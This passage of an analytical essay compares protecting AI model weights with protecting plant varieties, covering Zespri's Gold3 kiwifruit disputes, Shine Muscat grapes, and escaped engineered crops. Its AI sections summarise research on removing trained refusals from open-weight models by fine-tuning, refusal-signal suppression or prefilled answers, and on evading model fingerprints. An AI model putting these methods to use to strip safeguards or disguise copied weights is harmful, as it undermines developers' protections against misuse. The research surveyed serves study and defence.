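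According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), adapting a locked model to new work often disables the lock, so even an honest user can leave the model usable by anyone. The seed company had a similar problem, because seeds that missed their treatment stayed fertile.

### Training a published model to resist misuse

A developer who wants anyone to be able to run a model can't encrypt or lock it. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away. A defence called TAR tries to prevent this by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's training and adjusting the weights to make the attack less effective. Self-destructing models are meant to lose their general abilities if someone trains them on harmful tasks. They are the closest thing in AI to sterile seed, because the limit is built into the weights and needs no key.

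These defences haven't worked well so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of attack. It tried many settings for each attack and scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

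Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's general test score from 45 percent to about 18 percent, partly because the model answered in the wrong format. Size didn't help either, since a model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after training on just 64 harmful examples.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and a dataset that was only 2 percent harmful, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could stop honest users from removing safeguards by accident, but a determined attacker would train for longer on more harmful data.

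An attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports getting around both TAR and a self-destructing model by suppressing the internal signal that leads to a refusal, or by writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The harmful knowledge was still in the weights, and a mechanism that responds to retraining has no effect when the model isn't retrained. These results are less informative about models whose developers kept the dangerous material out of the training data, because those models contain less harmful knowledge to extract.

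### One unlocked copy is enough

A sterile cotton plant would grow and produce fibre with the lethal gene still in every cell. The farmer could use the plant without removing the gene, which would take a laboratory. Encrypted weights are different because the chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet practical for AI models. The decrypted weights therefore have to exist somewhere while the model runs, and anyone who copies them there gets an ordinary file with no limit on its use. A limit created by training stays in place while the model runs, but a user can remove it with free software on the same kind of hardware.

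Only one person has to unlock a protected weight file for others to use it, and the unlocked copy could reach a thousand people within hours. A laboratory that made sterile cotton fertile again would also save others from repeating the work, but growers would need several seasons to multiply the seed.

As with unencrypted copies, the risk grows with the number of copies. If 500 customers each kept an encrypted copy, and each copy independently had a 0.5 percent chance (an invented figure) of losing its protection in a year, the chance that at least one would be unlocked within the year would be about 92 percent. The owner can stop sending keys to a customer it no longer trusts, but this has no effect on a copy that no longer needs a key.

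### Who would accept the limits, and who would hold the keys?

Some customers have good reasons to want encrypted models. According to Google Cloud, organisations that must keep their data on their own premises have historically been unable to use the latest AI. Confidential computing can also hide customers' data from the model's owner. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that confidential computing will become the default way to use AI online, and notes that it can protect both the weights and users' questions. Customers could accept encrypted models for the privacy, much as corn farmers accepted hybrids for the better crop. People who now use open-weight models have less reason to switch, especially if they want to adapt the model themselves.

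Whoever holds the key could secretly unlock the weights. Using a cloud company's key service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the company could decrypt the weights. The model's owner can run its own service, though building a secure one is difficult. For models that need either of the top two levels of protection on RAND's scale, the key should be created inside the protected area and never leave it.

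Everyone has to trust the chip makers, whoever holds the key. NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each chip and runs a service that checks the attestations. Jain and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at about 92 percent.

This could give a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, a great deal of power. A developer could withhold a key during a dispute, or a government could order a chip maker to reject attestations from a whole country. Because attestation usually happens only at start-up, a model already running would probably continue until someone restarted it. After that, the customer would be as stuck as a farmer who had lost his supply of Zeneca's chemical. Like sterile seed, a key would also give its holder control that never expires and that can be enforced without going to court.

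How much this matters depends on what the encrypted model replaces. An API customer already depends on the developer, who may also be able to read his questions, so he would gain privacy without losing much independence. Someone who would otherwise have downloaded an open-weight model would lose the freedom to run it without permission. The objection is therefore strongest against a law requiring such limits on every capable model. The law could require several independent organisations to approve each release of a key. That would make it harder for one of them to unlock the weights secretly, but any one of them could then shut out a legitimate user.

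## Finding and pursuing unauthorised copies

If a copy escapes and still works, the owner has to find it, prove where it came from and decide how to respond. New Zealand's kiwifruit growers have had to do this for their most valuable variety, Gold3. FreshPlaza's *China's growing G3 plantings pressure Zespri's position* reports that unlicensed Gold3 in China now covers almost as much land as Gold3 in New Zealand.

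Zespri, a grower-owned company, exports nearly all of New Zealand's kiwifruit and sells the Gold3 variety under the name SunGold. Gold3 became essential after 2010, when a bacterial disease ruined the gold kiwifruit growers had planted earlier. Zespri holds the breeder's right, and growers bid for licences to plant it.

### How the vines reached China

In 2020 the New Zealand High Court established how Zespri's gold kiwifruit had reached orchards in China. According to the case summary in Andrew Brown's *Zespri Group Limited v Gao & Ors*, a Mr Gao exported budwood of Gold3 and a second gold variety in August 2012 and gave it to a Chinese grower, Mr Shu. Two months later Gao signed a document that claimed to license both varieties for all of China, though he had no power to do so. Shu showed the document to investors and local officials as proof that his orchards were legal. By 2016 the varieties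 were growing on five orchards covering about 174 hectares.

Gao's work in New Zealand gave him ready access to the plants, so he did not need to trespass. In July 2013 he and his wife took out licences to grow Gold3 on their New Zealand orchard. The licences required them to report any infringement they knew of, so Gao was in breach as soon as he signed. Another Chinese buyer agreed to take plants from him but backed out after discovering that Gao had no authority to sell them.

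Zespri sued in New Zealand, where Gao lived. It could not measure the sales it had lost or would lose, so the judge asked what a willing grower would have paid for permission. Zespri's 2016 licences had sold for NZ$171,000 per hectare, which gave

174.2 × $171,000 × ½ ≈ NZ$14.9 million.

She halved the sum because the varieties filled only part of each orchard and, more importantly, because Zespri could still enforce its separate rights in China.

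The Court of Appeal reduced the award to NZ$12.08 million in 2021. Andrew Brown's *Gao v Zespri Group Limited* explains that the evidence for the size of one orchard was too weak, and that the judge had put another at 33 hectares when it was 13.3. Zespri's investigators had estimated the areas on visits to China, and it is hard to measure an orchard without the owner's cooperation.

The appeal judges also ruled that a New Zealand breeder's right covers only what people do in New Zealand. Gao had infringed it by offering budwood for sale there and preparing it for export, but not by signing the false licence, because that concerned growing in China. A New Zealand court could therefore make Gao pay, but it could do nothing about the vines in China. The win "didn't change much", according to ABC's *Cuttings of prized SunGold kiwifruits were smuggled to China*, since Zespri estimated that China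 already had more than 5,000 hectares of unlicensed Gold3.

### Leaves from fourteen vines

Zespri had to win a case in China to get vines removed. In autumn 2022 its undercover agents visited an orchard in Hubei province with notaries, who could vouch for the evidence. According to Caixin Global's *China's Kiwi War Pits a Patent Against a Plant's Pedigree* (2025), the agents bought ten boxes of "Emperor's Golden Fruit", persuaded an employee to show them around, and picked leaves from 14 vines and a fruit from one of them. A laboratory found that the samples were identical or almost identical to Gold3.

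A DNA test of this kind compares places in the genome where varieties often differ. Suppose that two unrelated kiwifruit varieties have a 30 percent chance of matching at any one place, and that the places vary independently. Their chance of matching at 20 places is

0.3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 29 billion. A grafted vine should match its parent everywhere, apart from rare mutations.

Legal and illegal Gold3 have the same genes, so a DNA test can't show who grafted a vine or whether they had a licence. The test is still enough to identify illegal vines in an orchard that has no licence, but not illegal fruit in a shop, where Chinese fruit may be in a Zespri box. Since 2020, New Zealand's growers' association has therefore tested Zespri-branded fruit to find out where it was grown. Laboratories can do this by measuring the proportions of isotopes, slightly different forms of the same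 chemical element, which vary from place to place.

Zespri filed its Chinese suit in June 2023. In October 2025 the Wuhan Intermediate People's Court ordered the orchard's owner, Taoli Piaoxiang, to remove 260 hectares of vines and pay about 5.25 million yuan (NZ$1.28 million). Zespri (2025) partly credited a 2022 change in China's Seed Law that strengthened breeders' rights. The removal order went further than the company had expected. A year earlier, it had told growers that its legal efforts in China would protect the brand but not get plantings removed (Fox, 2024, *Zespri's warning over China production of pirated New Zealand-bred gold fruit*).

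Taoli Piaoxiang appealed to China's Supreme People's Court in November 2025. KPMG's *Field Notes* (2026) reports that the court has since upheld the rights of T&G, another New Zealand company, in a similar dispute. A grower had planted T&G's Scilate apple and sold the fruit under branding that resembled Envy, T&G's name for it.

### Whose plant was it first?

Taoli Piaoxiang's main defence is that Zespri's variety was itself taken from China. Kiwifruit is native there, and the company says Gold3 descends from two Chinese varieties, Jinfeng and Kuimi, which left the country without official approval. The breeders of both varieties say they never authorised Zespri's access to their plants in the 1980s. They wrote to Zespri in November 2023 and, after getting no reply, complained to China's agriculture ministry. In October 2024 Taoli Piaoxiang asked the ministry to cancel the breeder's right.

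Zespri answers that the law exempts the use of plants for research, and that its collaboration with Chinese institutions is well established. The ministry had not decided by December 2025. Caixin Global blames part of the uncertainty on unfinished legislation. In 2016 China joined the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, but its 2017 draft rules for applying the protocol have not come into force.

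The legal argument is difficult because the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognised countries' authority over their genetic resources, dates from 1992, after the plants had supposedly left. Breeders' rights also generally allow breeding from someone else's variety, but they don't allow grafting Gold3. The complaint may still influence officials and the public, and AI developers face a similar one. A copier can accuse the owner of a double standard, as China's government did over distillation, and that accusation is easy to make against a developer that trained its model on other people's writing without asking.

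### How much did the ruling remove?

Zespri's estimates of the unlicensed area have varied a good deal. RNZ's *China has more gold kiwifruit vines than New Zealand* (2022) reported 12,000 hectares in March 2022, when Covid restrictions were making orchards difficult to survey. Zespri's estimate five months later was 7,000 hectares, according to Fox's *Zespri says rogue growing of smuggled NZ gold kiwifruit in China continues* (2023). Fruitnet's *Kiwifruit marketer begins consultation on how it plans to tackle growing Gold3* gives the latest range.

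| Estimate for | Unlicensed Gold3 in China (hectares) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 2,500 | Caixin Global |
| Early 2021 | At least 5,500 | Fox |
| March 2022 | 12,000 | RNZ |
| August 2022 | 7,000 | Fox |
| April 2023 | 7,850 | Fox |
| October 2024 | 8,387 | Fox |
| 2025 | About 7,600 | Caixin Global |
| 2026 | 7,100 to 8,100 | Fruitnet |

In the acres that Caixin Global uses, the area grew from 6,100 in 2019 to 18,700 in 2025. The average yearly growth was

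(18,700 ÷ 6,100)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 20 percent.

At that rate, 18,700 acres would grow by about 3,800 the following year. The court ordered the removal of 260 hectares (about 640 acres), an area that new planting would replace in two months.

That comparison is too pessimistic, because most of the growth came before 2023. Since then the area has hardly changed, and less successful growers have moved to other crops. If planting has levelled off, growers will not automatically replace the vines that the court removes. But 260 hectares is only about 3.4 percent of the total, and Zespri took three years to get from the first leaf samples to a ruling, which the grower then appealed. Clearing the rest would take about 28 more cases of the same size, and most orchards are smaller. Zespri once identified 20 growers in Sichuan province with about 1,000 hectares between them, an average of 50 hectares each.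 At that size it would need nearly 150 cases.

The damages are unlikely to worry other growers much. Zespri's award is about NZ$4,900 per hectare, less than 3 percent of the 2016 licence price in New Zealand. A New Zealand licence also gives access to Zespri's marketing, so a Chinese grower would never have paid that much for permission alone. Losing mature vines is a much heavier penalty than the damages, but growers in Sichuan still told a visiting journalist that they didn't expect the ruling to stop planting.

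Chinese courts have been harsher on people who copied the label. Three people who sold local fruit online with counterfeit Zespri labels each received three years and nine months in prison and a 550,000 yuan fine. These cases are probably much easier to bring, because the seller has to display the label and anyone can compare it with a genuine one.

### Buying from the copiers

In 2021 Zespri proposed a one-year trial in which it would monitor some of the Chinese growers' orchards, buy their fruit and sell it, to find out whether a commercial arrangement was possible. The industry's regulator had already refused an earlier request because, according to Farmers Weekly, it thought the trial too risky for growers' rights and the value of their fruit. When Zespri then put the trial to its own growers, 70.5 percent supported it and 64.1 percent supported using the Zespri label in it, but each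 proposal needed 75 percent (Zespri, 2021).

The growers who voted no had a reasonable complaint. They had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars per hectare for their licences, and Zespri was proposing to deal with people who had paid nothing. They also worried that poor Chinese fruit would damage the brand. But the Chinese vines remained after the vote, and five years later Zespri is asking again from a weaker position. Fruitnet reports that 70 to 80 percent of the Chinese crop is now packed as first class, and that the share is rising quickly. A director of a new packhouse near Chengdu told Farmers Weekly that growers there study Zespri's methods and regard the company as "the gold standard to meet". Chinese growers now have their own packhouses, brands and customers, so they have less to gain from Zespri's help than they did in 2021.

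Under the new plan, Zespri would buy Chinese Gold3 when its own late-season fruit fell below a quality standard. Chinese fruit is on sale from September to March, when New Zealand's is running out or has been in storage for months. Zespri's chief executive, Jason Te Brake, said in SunLive's *Zespri chief* (2026) that the company could command a premium only if its quality justified it, and that customers said it currently did not, particularly late in the season. The alternative is to improve the New Zealand fruit with better storage and longer-lasting varieties. Espinoza Gutiérrez (2026), in *Zespri evaluates direct China sourcing to counter rising troubling unauthorized production*, reported at the end of October that Zespri had not decided between the two options. Growers will not vote on the plan before 2027.

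Zespri's sales in China have grown despite the copying, from NZ$500 million in 2018 to more than NZ$1.1 billion in 2024, while the unlicensed area tripled. According to Kuo's *佳沛* (2026), a New Zealand Gold3 licence cost NZ$684,000 per hectare in 2026, four times the 2016 price that the court used against Gao. Growers would hardly pay that if they expected copies to destroy the market. We can't tell how much higher sales would have been without the copies, but Arrow's prediction that competition drives the price down to the cost of copying has not come true for kiwifruit. Growing kiwifruit still takes land, labour and cold storage, and shoppers trust Zespri's label. Some of the Chinese fruit sells for 60 to 70 percent of Zespri's price.

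### Shine Muscat, with no right to enforce

Public breeding bodies spent about 30 years developing Japan's Shine Muscat grape, according to Malay Mail (2025), but nobody registered it abroad in time. When vines leaked to China around 2016, growers there could plant them without infringing any rights. DNA evidence would have proved that the grapes were Japanese, but the breeders had no right in China that a court could enforce.

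By 2020 China had planted 53,000 hectares of Shine Muscat, about seven times the area of unlicensed Gold3. The law may not explain the whole difference, since Shine Muscat may suit more Chinese farms. *農林水産物・食品の輸出拡大実行戦略の改訂*, an undated strategy paper from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, estimated the lost licence fees at ¥10 billion a year or more. *Japan Moves to Protect New Crop Varieties After Losing Shine Muscat* (Seo, 2026) cites a newer figure from Nikkei of at least ¥20 billion a year. Spread over 53,000 hectares, that is about ¥377,000 per hectare.

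Japan would probably not have collected all of that even with a valid right, because some growers would have planted something else to avoid the fee, and others would have planted without paying, as growers did with Gold3. But the estimate leaves out sales that Japanese growers lost in other countries. AgNavigator's *Grapes of wrath* (2025) reports that South Korea, which also grows the grape without paying, exports five times as much of it by value as Japan does.

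### Stopping the next leak at the border

Since Japan can't do much about vines already abroad, it has tried to stop new varieties from leaving. Until 2020 anyone could buy a seedling at a garden centre and send it overseas, because the breeder's right in that seedling ended with the sale. The 2020 revision of the seed law made an exception to this rule, which is known as exhaustion. Breeders can now name the countries where they allow a variety to be grown, and exporting a purchased seedling to any other country is an infringement punishable by up to ten years in prison or a ¥10 million fine.

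This did not stop the leaks. A 2025 government survey found 54 Japanese varieties on sale in China and South Korea under the same or similar names, up from 36 in 2020. The true increase is uncertain because the surveys used different methods and a seller may put a famous name on an ordinary plant.

Parliament revised the law again in July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the main changes in the bill, most of which were due to take effect on 1 December:

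- Breeders can get a court order against exports as soon as the government publishes their application, which closes the gap that the Asuki mandarin fell through.
- Storing seedlings for export can itself infringe, so a breeder can act before the plants reach a port.
- A court may presume that a seedling sold under a registered name is that variety, and the seller then has to show otherwise.
- Damages can exceed the ordinary licence fee.
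- Protection lasts ten years longer, which makes 40 years for perennial plants and 35 for others.

The rule on damages corrects an odd incentive. Suppose that a licence costs F, that a copier has a probability p of getting caught, and that the court makes him pay D. Copying is cheaper than asking for a licence whenever

p × D < F.

If the court awards only the ordinary fee, so that D = F, the copier never pays more than the honest grower and usually pays less. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, damages would have to be five times the fee for the copier to pay as much on average as the honest grower. The New Zealand judge based Gao's damages on an ordinary licence fee, but she also ordered him to stop, and such an order can cost a grower much more than the fee.

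Customs officers also need a quick way to recognise a variety. *'シャインマスカット'の簡易迅速な識別法の開発* (Takabatake, 2025) describes a test that identifies Shine Muscat from 10 milligrams of grape skin in under an hour and a half. The test copies a stretch of DNA particular to the variety until there is enough to detect, and one version shows the result on a strip readable by eye. The developers intend it for grapes coming back into Japan, where the breeder does have a right.

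New Zealand announced similar but smaller changes in May 2026. Bay of Plenty Times' *Kiwifruit exports* (2026) reports that the government proposes to add five years to the term of breeders' rights and let breeders enforce them from the day they apply.

### The quarrel over licensing growers abroad

In September 2025 it emerged that Japan's farm ministry had also discussed licensing New Zealand growers to produce Shine Muscat grapes. New Zealand harvests in the opposite season, so its grapes would compete little with fresh Japanese ones. The licences would earn fees, and the minister, Koizumi Shinjiro, thought such contracts might also be a way to "assert the legitimacy of Japanese Shine Muscat" against unlicensed fruit.

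Nagasaki Kotaro, the governor of Yamanashi, a major grape-growing prefecture, protested that licensing could bring the local industry to "the brink of collapse". He said plant-health rules still kept Japanese farmers from exporting to many countries, and that he had not seen one new market open in six years as governor. He did not object to foreign production in principle, but argued that if licensed foreign growers reached those markets first, his farmers would lose their chance. Koizumi promised not to proceed without the consent of growers and governors.

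Nagasaki's argument resembles that of the New Zealand growers who voted no in 2021. In both cases the variety's owner could gain from licensing while existing growers lost. The ministry has kept the policy, and in July 2026 it certified J-PLANTS, a specialist body founded by Japan's farm cooperatives and others, to license varieties at home and abroad, collect royalties, watch for illegal growing and manage lawsuits. J-PLANTS will start with about ten varieties already registered abroad. A single breeder can rarely do this work. NARO, which bred Asuki, handled 49 enquiries about infringement in 2024, and only six concerned cases overseas.

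### How to recognise a copied model

An AI developer looking for copies also needs a fingerprint, a measurable feature that shows one model to be a copy or descendant of another. An exact copy is easy to identify if both files are available, but most copiers change the weights by compressing them or training them further. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases.

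One test for whether two models share an origin relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training. Each layer contains thousands of small units, and a developer can rearrange them without affecting the model's answers, as long as their connections move with them. If two developers start from separate random numbers, there is no reason for the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth in the other. The investigator measures how alike the two models are with their units in the original order, then shuffles one model's units 99 times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order has only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. More shuffles can give stronger evidence that the models are related.

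Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief can defeat the simple version by shuffling the model's units, so they built a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same text. It withstood such changes in their experiments and could identify which parts of a model came from another, but unlike the simple version, it does not give an exact error rate.

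An investigator usually can't get a suspect model's weights and has to rely on its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether a suspect model agreed with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 small models, 90 to 95 percent of those they flagged were descendants, and they found 80 to 90 percent of all the descendants. An owner can use the method to decide which models to investigate, but with up to one in ten accusations wrong, it isn't strong enough evidence to sue on alone.

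A question prepared in advance can be more precise. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, asked for a random number and added a string of odd-looking text chosen to make one particular model give a predetermined number. A single question identified that model more than 95 percent of the time and wrongly identified another less than 0.2 percent of the time. Suppose an owner puts such a question to 10,000 AI services, ten of which secretly run its model. At those rates, the question would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 20 innocent services. A second question, if its errors are independent of the first's, would leave about nine real copies and almost no false alarms.

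Developers can also plant a mark by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that such marks could survive later fine-tuning. Each check reveals a question that the copier can then block, so developers need many marks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 marks into an 8-billion-parameter model without noticeably harming its performance.

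These marks are much less reliable against someone who expects them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues got past ten published schemes while keeping the models useful. The company running a copy controls its inputs and outputs, so it can refuse strange questions or alter answers that the model gives with suspicious certainty, whereas a kiwifruit grower has no comparable way to disguise the DNA in a leaf.

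Marks have an advantage over DNA because the owner can put a different one in each customer's copy. Zespri can't trace a vine in Sichuan to a particular New Zealand orchard, since all Gold3 vines have the same genes. In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared online and performed surprisingly well. Within days, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, and mentioned that the copy was watermarked.

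Unplanned quirks in a model can sometimes reveal that it was copied. In 2024 some Stanford students published Llama3-V, which turned out to be able to read ancient Chinese characters from a set of bamboo strips. A team linked to Tsinghua University had scanned and labelled those strips itself and had not published the data. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua team's model. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

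### A private copy gives nothing to sample

All these tests require either the suspect model's weights or its answers. Outsiders can get neither if a company uses stolen weights only for its own staff, or if an intelligence service uses them to find flaws in software. An investigator would need a search warrant or a source inside the organisation to examine a private server.

Fingerprints suit an owner mainly concerned about revenue, because a copy that competes for customers has to be on sale somewhere. They are little help against misuse, since the most dangerous holders have little reason to offer the model to strangers. The owner's records of outgoing data may be the only evidence that a copy kept private exists.

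Distillation also weakens the evidence of copying. A student model starts from its own random initial weights, so comparing the two models' weights should show no relationship to the teacher, and similar answers could come from similar training data. Even with a perfect match, the developer may have no right to enforce against a stranger who has its model, as Japan found with Shine Muscat grapes.

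### The LLaMA leak

The best-documented leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. The largest model was about 130 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection can transfer in 17 minutes.

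That March, Meta sent takedown notices to websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub. A website can remove a file or a link, but a torrent has no central server to shut down, and the people who already had the weights kept them. Nobody knew whether Meta even had a copyright to base the notices on. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop.

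Meta's terms still influenced people who had a reputation to protect. The academic team behind Vicuna, a popular model built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Users had to get the original weights separately and add the differences to them. This kept the team within the licence, but it did little to contain LLaMA because anyone could download the original from the torrent.

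In June two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risks of releasing the model. In July the company published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and allowed most businesses to use them. The leaked model was obsolete within five months. Meta already favoured open research and might have released Llama 2 anyway, but the release gave people using LLaMA without permission a better model they could use legally.

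### Sue, license, outpace or accept

Lawsuits have worked best against people who could not hide and had something to lose. Zespri won damages from Gao at home and a removal order against a large orchard, but only because it had registered Gold3 in China and could obtain a sample. A developer whose weights appear in a competitor's product may be in a similar position. But the Wuhan case took more than two years from filing to ruling, and a leading model may lose most of its commercial value faster than that. The developer would then sue mainly to deter the next copier, which requires damages well above the price of a licence.

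Licensing copiers brings in some money from copies the owner can't remove and gives the copiers a reason to meet the owner's standards. It also annoys those who paid from the start, as Zespri and Koizumi found, and may encourage others to copy first and negotiate later. The owner can reduce that risk by making late licences more expensive than early ones, and by offering them before the copiers have built their own brands. Moonshot already uses a revenue threshold for its open-weight model Kimi K3 to target businesses large enough to be worth billing.

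Zespri has so far relied mostly on selling a better product than the copiers. This strategy should suit AI developers even more, because they may replace their best model within months. A new kiwifruit variety can take up to 20 years, and fewer than 1 percent of candidates reach the market, according to the head of New Zealand's Kiwifruit Breeding Centre. Someone who steals a model's weights can't easily produce the next model. A good reputation also helps, provided the owner has registered the name. Tochigi Prefecture in Japan bred the Skyberry strawberry, but a Chinese company registered the name as a trademark in China (*Can New Law End Outflow of Japanese Agricultural Brands?*).

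Sometimes it makes sense to leave an unauthorised copy alone. Mensch did not try to suppress Miqu, and jokingly suggested that the person who had posted it might credit Mistral. The model was old, and a takedown campaign would have cost more than it saved. Breeders eventually have to accept copying because their rights expire. Zespri's protection for Gold3 in Chile ends in 2029 (Gutiérrez, 2026, *Zespri confirms that Gold3 variety protection in Chile will expire in 2029*). The company is already considering what will happen when other people can grow Gold3 there.

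None of these responses does much about a copy that is dangerous in itself. A licensed copy can do as much harm as a stolen one, and a better model on the market doesn't make the old one safer. A lawsuit could help if it reached every holder, but nobody knows who the holders are once the model has been shared by torrent. The developer can still tell the people most at risk what the stolen model can do, so that they can fix the flaws it might find in their systems before someone uses it against them.

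## Containing plants that spread without help

Mr Gao deliberately sent budwood to China, and Vernon Bowman deliberately planted his beans, but plants also spread when nobody wants them to. The owner then has to rely on barriers, and somebody has to clean up if the barriers fail. Engineered crops offer good evidence on both barriers and clean-up, because a laboratory can identify the inserted gene wherever it spreads.

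### Bentgrass beyond the control area

Creeping bentgrass is a fine-leaved grass that covers many golf greens. In the 1990s Monsanto and Scotts, an American lawn-care company, engineered a version that survives glyphosate, so that groundskeepers could spray a whole green and kill only the weeds. Bentgrass is unusually hard to contain because it lives for years, the wind carries its pollen, its seeds are the size of fleas, its stems put down roots as they creep, and it crosses with several wild grasses.

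In 2002 Scotts planted about 160 hectares of engineered bentgrass for seed near Madras, Oregon, while the grass was still an experimental crop under federal regulation. The state had set up a 4,500-hectare control area to keep engineered and conventional bentgrass physically apart, according to Oregon Administrative Rules' *Bentgrass Control Area in Jefferson County*. Officials chose a site across the mountains from the Willamette Valley, the centre of a grass-seed industry worth $1 billion a year. In High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*, Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, says she warned the government that allowing the seed fields amounted to releasing the grass.

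The fields flowered in June 2003. That August, two windstorms scattered cut seed heads that were drying in rows, and some landed outside the control area. This account comes from *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* (2016), an environmental study by APHIS, the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that regulates engineered plants.

Pollen travelled further than the seed. In *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (2004), Watrud, Lee and colleagues used ordinary bentgrass plants as pollen traps and also collected seed from grasses already growing in the area. They sprayed seedlings grown from both groups' seed with glyphosate and confirmed the inserted gene in surviving offspring of 75 of the 138 trap plants and 29 of the 69 resident plants. Most of these parent plants were within 2 kilometres downwind, but the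 furthest, a trap plant, was 21 kilometres away.

Only about 1 percent of bentgrass pollen is still alive two hours after release. In that time, a breeze of 10.5 kilometres per hour can carry it 21 kilometres, and a large field releases so much pollen that even 1 percent is a great many grains. Distance therefore sharply reduces the number of crosses but does not eliminate them.

Scotts destroyed the crop after the 2003 harvest, but the gene kept spreading. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith tested seed from the surrounding area for four years (*Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, 2017). Of the seedlings from ordinary creeping bentgrass, 2.7 percent were resistant in 2003, 1.25 percent in 2004, 0.25 percent in 2005 and none in 2006, although the survey area changed each year. With the fields gone, the later pollen must have come mainly from plants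 that had escaped. Some of it fertilised redtop, a related grass, whose seed was still producing a few resistant hybrids in 2006.

Scotts had also grown the grass in Idaho, where the company destroyed the last plants in 2006. Four years later, landowners across the Snake River in Malheur County, Oregon, noticed that glyphosate no longer killed the bentgrass in their irrigation ditches. Nobody has confirmed how the grass got there.

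Years of spraying and digging have made the escaped grass rare but have not eliminated it. In spring 2015 Scotts found 116 plants in the 86,263 acres it searched around the Madras fields, and 478 in 82,182 acres of Malheur County. A year later the company counted 441 around Madras and 424 in Malheur County, according to the Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows*. The apparent fourfold increase around Madras may partly reflect a better search. A few hundred plants are enough for the grass to spread again if the searching stops.

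### Who removes the grass now

APHIS fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007, the largest penalty it could impose. In 2015, Scotts agreed with APHIS not to sell the grass. APHIS says Scotts also committed to controlling the escaped plants for ten years, but High Country News reports that the company had to pay for removal only until 2018 and then provide advice until 2023.

In January 2017 APHIS stopped regulating the grass. Its *Record of Decision* explains that the law allowed the agency to regulate engineered organisms only if they might be plant pests, such as insects or fungi that injure plants. Clogging ditches and surviving the usual weedkiller don't make the grass a plant pest. The agency acknowledged that growers might have some extra herbicide costs but argued that they would have the same costs if regulation continued.

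Malheur County had already listed the grass as a noxious weed in 2016. According to a county public notice, landowners and public bodies must control listed weeds on their own land. Scotts' obligations have now ended by either account, so unless the company volunteers, the work falls to people who never planted the grass. High Country News reported the cost as $250,000 a year, so the fine would have covered two years.

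The grass has not caused the ecological disaster that some campaigners predicted. Its resistance to glyphosate helps it only where someone sprays glyphosate. Mallory-Smith worries more about a weedy plant engineered to tolerate drought, salt or heat, which could benefit from its new trait almost anywhere.

### The rice that customers found

The escape of LibertyLink 601 rice did far more financial damage, even though the rice was harmless as far as anyone could tell. It was engineered to survive another weedkiller, glufosinate, and was field-tested from 1998 to 2001. Its developer, Aventis CropScience, never brought it to market. The German company Bayer acquired the rice when it bought Aventis CropScience in 2002.

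In January 2006 an export customer told Riceland Foods, an Arkansas farmers' cooperative, that its rice contained an engineered trait. Riceland at first suspected stray corn or soybeans in the shipment. In May it sampled rice from several storage sites and found the trait across the growing region. Bayer identified the variety, which made up about 6 in every 10,000 grains, and informed the government at the end of July. The public learned of it on 18 August, five years after the trials ended.

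Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and the European Union demanded proof that each shipment was free of the variety. Rice futures fell by about 14 percent within days. In November 2006 the Department of Agriculture declared that the variety no longer needed regulation, but foreign customers did not have to accept it.

Investigators traced the gene to Cheniere, a popular variety for which a Louisiana State University research station produced foundation seed, the stock from which seed growers multiply a variety. The station had also hosted trials of the engineered rice. After more than a year, the investigators still couldn't tell whether pollen or a mix-up of seed had caused the contamination, and the department took no action against Bayer. The contamination's location mattered more than its initial size because seed growers copied the gene along with the variety, so a few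 stray grains in the foundation seed could spread it to farms in several states.

Farmers had more success in court. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay about 11,000 growers up to $750 million, or about $68,000 each on average. The maximum total was 1,500 times the fine in the bentgrass case.

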